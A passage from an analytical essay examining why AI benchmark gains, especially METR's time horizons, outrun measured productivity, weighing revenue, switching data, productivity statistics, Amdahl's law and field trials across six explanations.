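Revenue growth and METR's trend have both sped up, which offers a little support for the capability measures. Combined revenue growth rose from 3.1 times a year in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025 and 7.5 times in early 2026. But the steeper trend on METR's chart dates from 2024, and most of the acceleration in revenue came more than a year later. Such a delay is plausible if customers respond only when agents become reliable enough, but that explanation would have fitted many other dates equally well.

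### Switching after a release

Data on which models customers choose in the weeks after a release avoids several of these problems. The number of AI users hardly changes in a few weeks, and customers can pick any model on the market, so a shift in spending mostly reflects how the models compare in quality and price.

GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, did badly on this test. Its share of API spending was 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 around that model's release in September, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Some early testers disliked working with GPT-6.2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on release day that the model was very smart, but that OpenAI had a lot to do to make its models easier to use and work with. Few benchmarks measure how easy a model is to use and work with, which customers evidently care about.

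GPT-6.2 also had strong competition. Forlini notes that Google's new Neon model was gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many companies' models. A model can lose share because it is worse than its predecessor or because its rivals are better, so switching data are most useful for ranking models on sale at the same time.

Total revenue is a much blunter guide to a release. TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimates that OpenAI's run rate rose by 13.4% in the four weeks around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. That looks like a response to the new model. But OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third, as Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports, and 50% in 13 weeks is

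1.5^(4/13) ≈ 1.13

or 13% every four weeks. The launch period was therefore about average for the quarter.

The timing also weakens the claim that GPT-6.2 caused the slowdown. TickerTrends, a data vendor, finds growth of just 1.9% from 2 October to 25 November, and GPT-6.2 was released only about eight days before the end of that period. A poor reception can explain why growth didn't recover, but not why it slowed before the release. TickerTrends estimates OpenAI's November run rate at $56 billion, above the reported $50 billion, so its figures are better for comparing weeks than for judging the company's size.

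Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's, saying that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Yet the AI judge in GDPval-AA rated Opus 5 well above Fable 5. If Mowshowitz is right about the cause, customers and the AI judge disagreed about Opus 5. This is one commentator's explanation, though, and Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer.

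Customers don't always move to the higher-scoring model even when they can. After the suspension of Fable 5 ended, for instance, developers who had tried it early named it in only 27% of their pull requests. Price and habit could both explain that. To measure the value of an improvement, a researcher would want to compare what the same customers spend on an old model and a new one while both are on sale at known prices. If customers freely pay three times as much for the new model, the improvement must be worth at least the extra price to them on the tasks they use it for.

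### The productivity statistics

Official statistics measure labour productivity as output per hour worked. They cover nearly the whole economy and AI companies have no influence over them, but they are very noisy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Growth over the year to that quarter was only 1.9%.

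Productivity growth is steadier when averaged over several years. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming calculated in a November 2025 St. Louis Fed article that productivity had grown by about 2.2% a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, compared with 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2019. Over two and a half years, the difference adds up to just under 2%. They separately estimated from workers' own reports of time saved that generative AI could have raised productivity by up to 1.3%.

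AI could therefore account for much of the increase, but the two figures don't confirm each other. Many things besides AI changed after the pandemic, and the second figure depends on self-reported time savings. In METR's 2025 trial, participants reported that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Company executives report much smaller effects. Nine in ten of those Yotzov's team surveyed said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or just under half a percentage point a year. In the Census Bureau's survey, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment.

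Forecasts for the next decade differ even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add no more than about 0.7% to total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) over ten years, or under a tenth of a percentage point a year. Anthropic's researchers first estimated from Claude conversations that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, then lowered that to around 1 point after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. Most of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect and how much time it will save on each.

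A large benefit to users can still be too small to see in the national figures. Suppose AI doubles a person's speed for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week. They get through 41.5 hours' worth of work, a gain of just under 4%. If a quarter of workers do this, the economy's output rises by a little under 1%. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Quarterly growth rates routinely move by ten times as much.

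Some benefits never enter the statistics. If someone gets free medical or tax advice from ChatGPT instead of paying for it, they are better off, but measured output may fall. Firms can also take years to reorganize their work around a new technology. But building data centres raises measured output whether or not anyone gets useful work out of them.

Comparing industries that adopted AI at different times would control for ups and downs that affect the whole economy. The adoption dates would have to come from a survey like the Census Bureau's, which has changed its question twice in a year.

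## Why benchmark gains outrun measured productivity

METR's time horizon now grows about tenfold a year, and no study of real work has found productivity growing at anything like that rate. There are six main explanations, and several can be true together. Some imply that test scores overstate AI's usefulness by a roughly constant factor, which leaves the growth rate intact. Others imply that the overstatement grows as models improve, so the scores also exaggerate how fast AI is becoming useful.

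### Working alone and helping an expert

A time horizon describes an agent working alone, while uplift depends on how much of a person's time the agent uses up and how fast that person already is. Adding instruction time to the formula that Patwardhan and colleagues used for GDPval gives an expected time of

I + C + (1 − p)H

where I and C are the minutes spent instructing the agent and checking its work, p is its chance of success, and H is the time the person needs alone.

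If instructing an AI agent takes 10 minutes, checking its work takes 30, and it succeeds half the time, whether it saves time depends on how quickly the person could do the task alone, which they must do when the agent fails. A newcomer who would take 120 minutes alone takes 100 on average with the agent (40 to instruct and check, plus half of 120), which saves 20 minutes. An expert who knows the project might take only 60 minutes alone, but would take 70 on average with the agent (40 plus half of 60), which is 10 minutes longer.

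METR measures task length in newcomers' time, so this agent has a two-hour horizon. The table shows other horizons, assuming a slope of 1:

| Horizon | Success rate | Newcomer with AI (120 minutes alone) | Expert with AI (60 minutes alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33% | 120 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 2 hours | 50% | 100 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 4 hours | 67% | 80 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 8 hours | 80% | 64 minutes | 52 minutes |
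| 16 hours | 89% | 53 minutes | 47 minutes |

A one-hour horizon and a slowdown for experts can therefore both be true. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk, Joel Becker, a lead researcher on METR's developer trial, similarly said that comparing AI with an expert who is new to a task is different from comparing it with someone who knows the work deeply.

The table also implies that the expert's speed grows more slowly than the horizon. Four doublings of the horizon take the expert from 0.75 to about 1.3 times their unaided speed, and even a perfect agent couldn't get them past 1.5 (60/40) unless instructing and checking got quicker. Handing over bigger tasks would help, because 40 minutes of instructing and checking is a smaller share of a week's work. But METR warns that halving the number of interventions an agent needs may not halve the human work, because the remaining failures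 are probably more complicated.

Kwa and colleagues measured the times needed for this calculation when they tested models on issues in METR's own code. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Checking an AI attempt took maintainers 3.5 minutes on average and contractors 8, so knowing the code sped up the work far more than the checking. If the AI succeeds half the time and instructing it takes no time, using it cuts the contractor's expected time from 81 minutes to 48.5 but raises the maintainer's from 5 to 6. The maintainer might break even, since easy issues are quicker to check than average.

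The developer trial's screen recordings fit this account. Becker and colleagues found that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. But they were free to ignore the AI, and they used it on about 84% of the recorded tasks where they could. The time spent instructing and checking it therefore explains the slowdown only if developers were also too optimistic about when it was worth using.

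### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR's tasks are self-contained, their environments mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. Reanalysis of METR's data has shown that errors in the human times mostly affect the level of the estimated time horizons. It is harder to settle whether the tasks resemble real work.

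Kwa's team tried to measure how benchmark tasks differ from real work by listing 16 features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. METR's longer tasks had 3.2 of these features on average, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for task length.

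But messiness didn't seem to slow progress. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for tidier and messier tasks alike. This is the best evidence that tidy tasks inflate measured capability but not its growth rate, though it doesn't cover work as messy as writing a research paper. The team also chose messiness features they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the 8-point penalty may not apply to later models.

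Some of what real jobs require has little to do with how capable a model is. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails when most take far less than an hour. It answered that models largely lack the necessary information, such as the sender's schedule, what they discussed last week and whether they want a job they've been offered. Supplying this information might mean recording people's conversations. If nobody does so, models could keep improving without getting much better at handling someone's email, so their usefulness for that work would grow more slowly than their capability as well as lag behind it.

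Horizons also differ greatly between fields. The same essay cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs would have had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. Nobody could have used the trend in chess to predict when computers would do office work. Software is closer to other office work than chess is, but by one estimate only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely.

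The 50% time horizon can also grow faster, at least for a while, than AI's ability to do work that needs fewer failures. Epoch AI extrapolated METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and estimated a horizon of under one minute at 99% success, compared with about an hour at 50%. METR says its tasks can't measure 99% horizons, so the 99% figure is only illustrative. The tasks can measure 80% horizons, which have sometimes grown more slowly than 50% horizons. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about 3.6 times, while the 80% horizon doubled only twice. The 80% horizon then made up much of the difference with Claude Mythos Preview.

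### Bottlenecks outside coding

Even a perfect coding agent speeds up only the coding. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change:

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is 30% of a job and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37, times as fast. Making coding 20 times as fast raises that only to 1.40, and the limit is 1.43. This explanation predicts a gap in growth rates because, once coding is fast, further improvements in coding hardly speed up the whole job unless AI starts to help with the other 70%.

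Code review became such a bottleneck at the company that set out to double its output. In a study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests there grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing. Bottlenecks can therefore move or shrink, and when they do, a calculation that holds f fixed will be too pessimistic.

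METR's assessment of Anthropic also counts against a hard limit in AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Amdahl's law can be used to calculate total output from the speed of coding. In a July 2026 note, Kwa does the reverse, using the amount of code to estimate the speed-up of the people writing it. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

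Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instant, they would have twice as much time for everything else. They could then do twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code suggests that they found worthwhile uses for the extra code, so the example's assumption of a strict bottleneck can't be right.

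Kwa therefore uses a standard economic formula in which more code always helps, but by less and less:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable, and assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If the new code is as good as the old, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

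The answer depends surprisingly little on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce that much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and AI need only have made it about five times as fast. The overall gain is similar in both cases:

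| Assumptions | Gain in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| All code equally useful, standard formula | 2.83 times |
| Code a better or worse substitute for other work | 2.75 to 2.91 times |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| Same, with AI code also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be | 1.84 to 2.08 times |

The share of time spent coding matters more. If coding was 30% of the job, as in the Amdahl example, the gain would be 8^0.3, or 1.87 times. It would reach 2 times only if coding was at least a third of the job.

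The main objection is that eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful code. The 1.83 in the last row comes from ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, who wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa replies that most of Anthropic's increase came after AI was already writing most of the code. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones.

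Researchers may also be writing code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. If AI code were 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it were worthless, the real increase would be 2.7-fold, and each researcher's gain would be about 1.6-fold.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 times, and he says that others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that people write code only when it is the best use of their time, which is doubtful if they also do it because working with AI is fun. The eightfold figure covers everyone at Anthropic who contributes code, so some of the increase may be in products rather than research. But Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with coding, which is probably too pessimistic. If AI made everything else 1.3 times as fast, the result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

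Kwa's reasoning is therefore better evidence against a strict bottleneck than for any particular number. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which also accounts for computing power, even a value of 2.83 would make the company's research only 1.77 times as fast if computing power stayed fixed.

### Training on what a program can check

Companies can train models directly on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Automatic scoring makes a task convenient both for METR's tests and for training. METR's note on the limits of time horizons says that test designers would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies train on to avoid overestimating real-world performance, which is hard.

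*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that companies could easily target METR's time-horizon measure. According to public descriptions, most of METR's tasks lasting about 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has said it targets those skills. This shows that training on those skills would raise a model's measured time horizon, but not that any company does the training for that reason. If customers want the same skills, the training also makes the models more useful.

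This explanation gives the strongest reason of the six to doubt that test scores and usefulness grow at the same rate, because each round of training could raise scores on checkable tasks more than it improves other work. WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with this explanation, since companies haven't aimed their training at that kind of test. But on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results, the odds of success have grown at least as fast as we would expect from METR's tests. So the evidence so far doesn't show that hard-to-check work in general is falling further behind checkable tasks.

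The boost from this training could also run out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* suggested in 2025 that it might be a one-time gain from easy improvements. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. Growth hadn't slowed by November, according to Kinniment and colleagues.

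### Slow adaptation

A new model can't raise output until people change how they work with it. Economists have likewise argued that computers raised productivity between the 1970s and 1990s only when firms also reorganized work and trained staff.

The delay is clearest at the company that He's team studied. Output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target, and it doubled only in the tenth month. Individual developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. Better models came out during those months, so practice may not explain all of the increase.

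A fixed delay in adopting models lowers the level of capability people use without changing its growth rate. If people take nine months to make full use of a model and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, they always work as if the horizon were about 5.7 times shorter than it is (2^(9/3.6)). With the old seven-month doubling time, the factor would be only 2.4. So when progress speeds up, the gap widens for a while even if people adapt as quickly as before. It would keep widening if each new model took longer to get used to than the last.

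Lack of practice is a weaker explanation for METR's 2025 slowdown. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, although too few developers had used it for much longer to rule out later learning.

### Gains that field studies miss

AI may also be raising productivity in ways that researchers fail to record. In METR's follow-up trial, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Hua's study of model upgrades mostly measured whether pull requests were merged, and nearly all of them already were, which left little room for improvement.

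Developers' refusals to submit some tasks can hide growth in the saving from AI as well as lower the measured saving, because refusals become more common as AI becomes more useful. If the true saving rises from 10% to 19% in a year, but developers start withholding the tasks that AI helps with most, the measured saving could fall from 10% to 5%.

But many field studies overstate the gains from AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, even though the tasks took them longer. Counting lines would have shown a large gain. Surveys of how much faster people feel have a similar problem. Missed gains are therefore a good reason to distrust particular results, such as METR's follow-up, but they can't explain why field evidence in general trails the benchmarks.

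### Which explanations fit which findings

| Finding | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers took 19% longer with AI | Time spent instructing and checking, combined with over-optimism; missing knowledge of the project | Bottlenecks outside coding, because the trial timed only tasks that the developers did themselves |
| An agent with a 12-hour horizon completed 4.2% of freelance projects | Test tasks unlike the projects; training on checkable work | Slow adaptation, because nobody worked with the agent |
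| Maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed tests | Tests that check less than a maintainer does; training on such tests | Slow adaptation and bottlenecks, for the same reason |
| Adopters of coding agents changed over eight times as many lines but published only a fifth more releases | Bottlenecks after coding; extra code of little value | Tidy test tasks, because the code came from real projects |
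| Better models in 2026 didn't raise the share of pull requests merged | A measure with little room to rise; unchanged habits | Refusals to work without AI, because nobody had to |
| Nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity | Light use; bottlenecks; slow adaptation | Refusals to work without AI, again because nobody had to |

Slow adaptation can't fully explain why benchmark gains outrun measured productivity, since agents also fall short of their test scores when they work alone. It is popular as a general explanation because it implies that the missing gains will come later. Tidy benchmark tasks and training on checkable work explain the agents' failures much better, but they don't explain why a model that does well on real code makes so little difference to how much software people release.

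Checking and bottlenecks are a more certain explanation for the difference in growth rates than anything about training. Even if METR's tasks were perfectly realistic, a tenfold increase in the time horizon wouldn't make people ten times as productive at the jobs they already do. Uplift could grow faster if AI took over the checking and the other steps, or if people gave it work they could never have done themselves. Trials that give people the same tasks each year would measure the first effect but miss the second.
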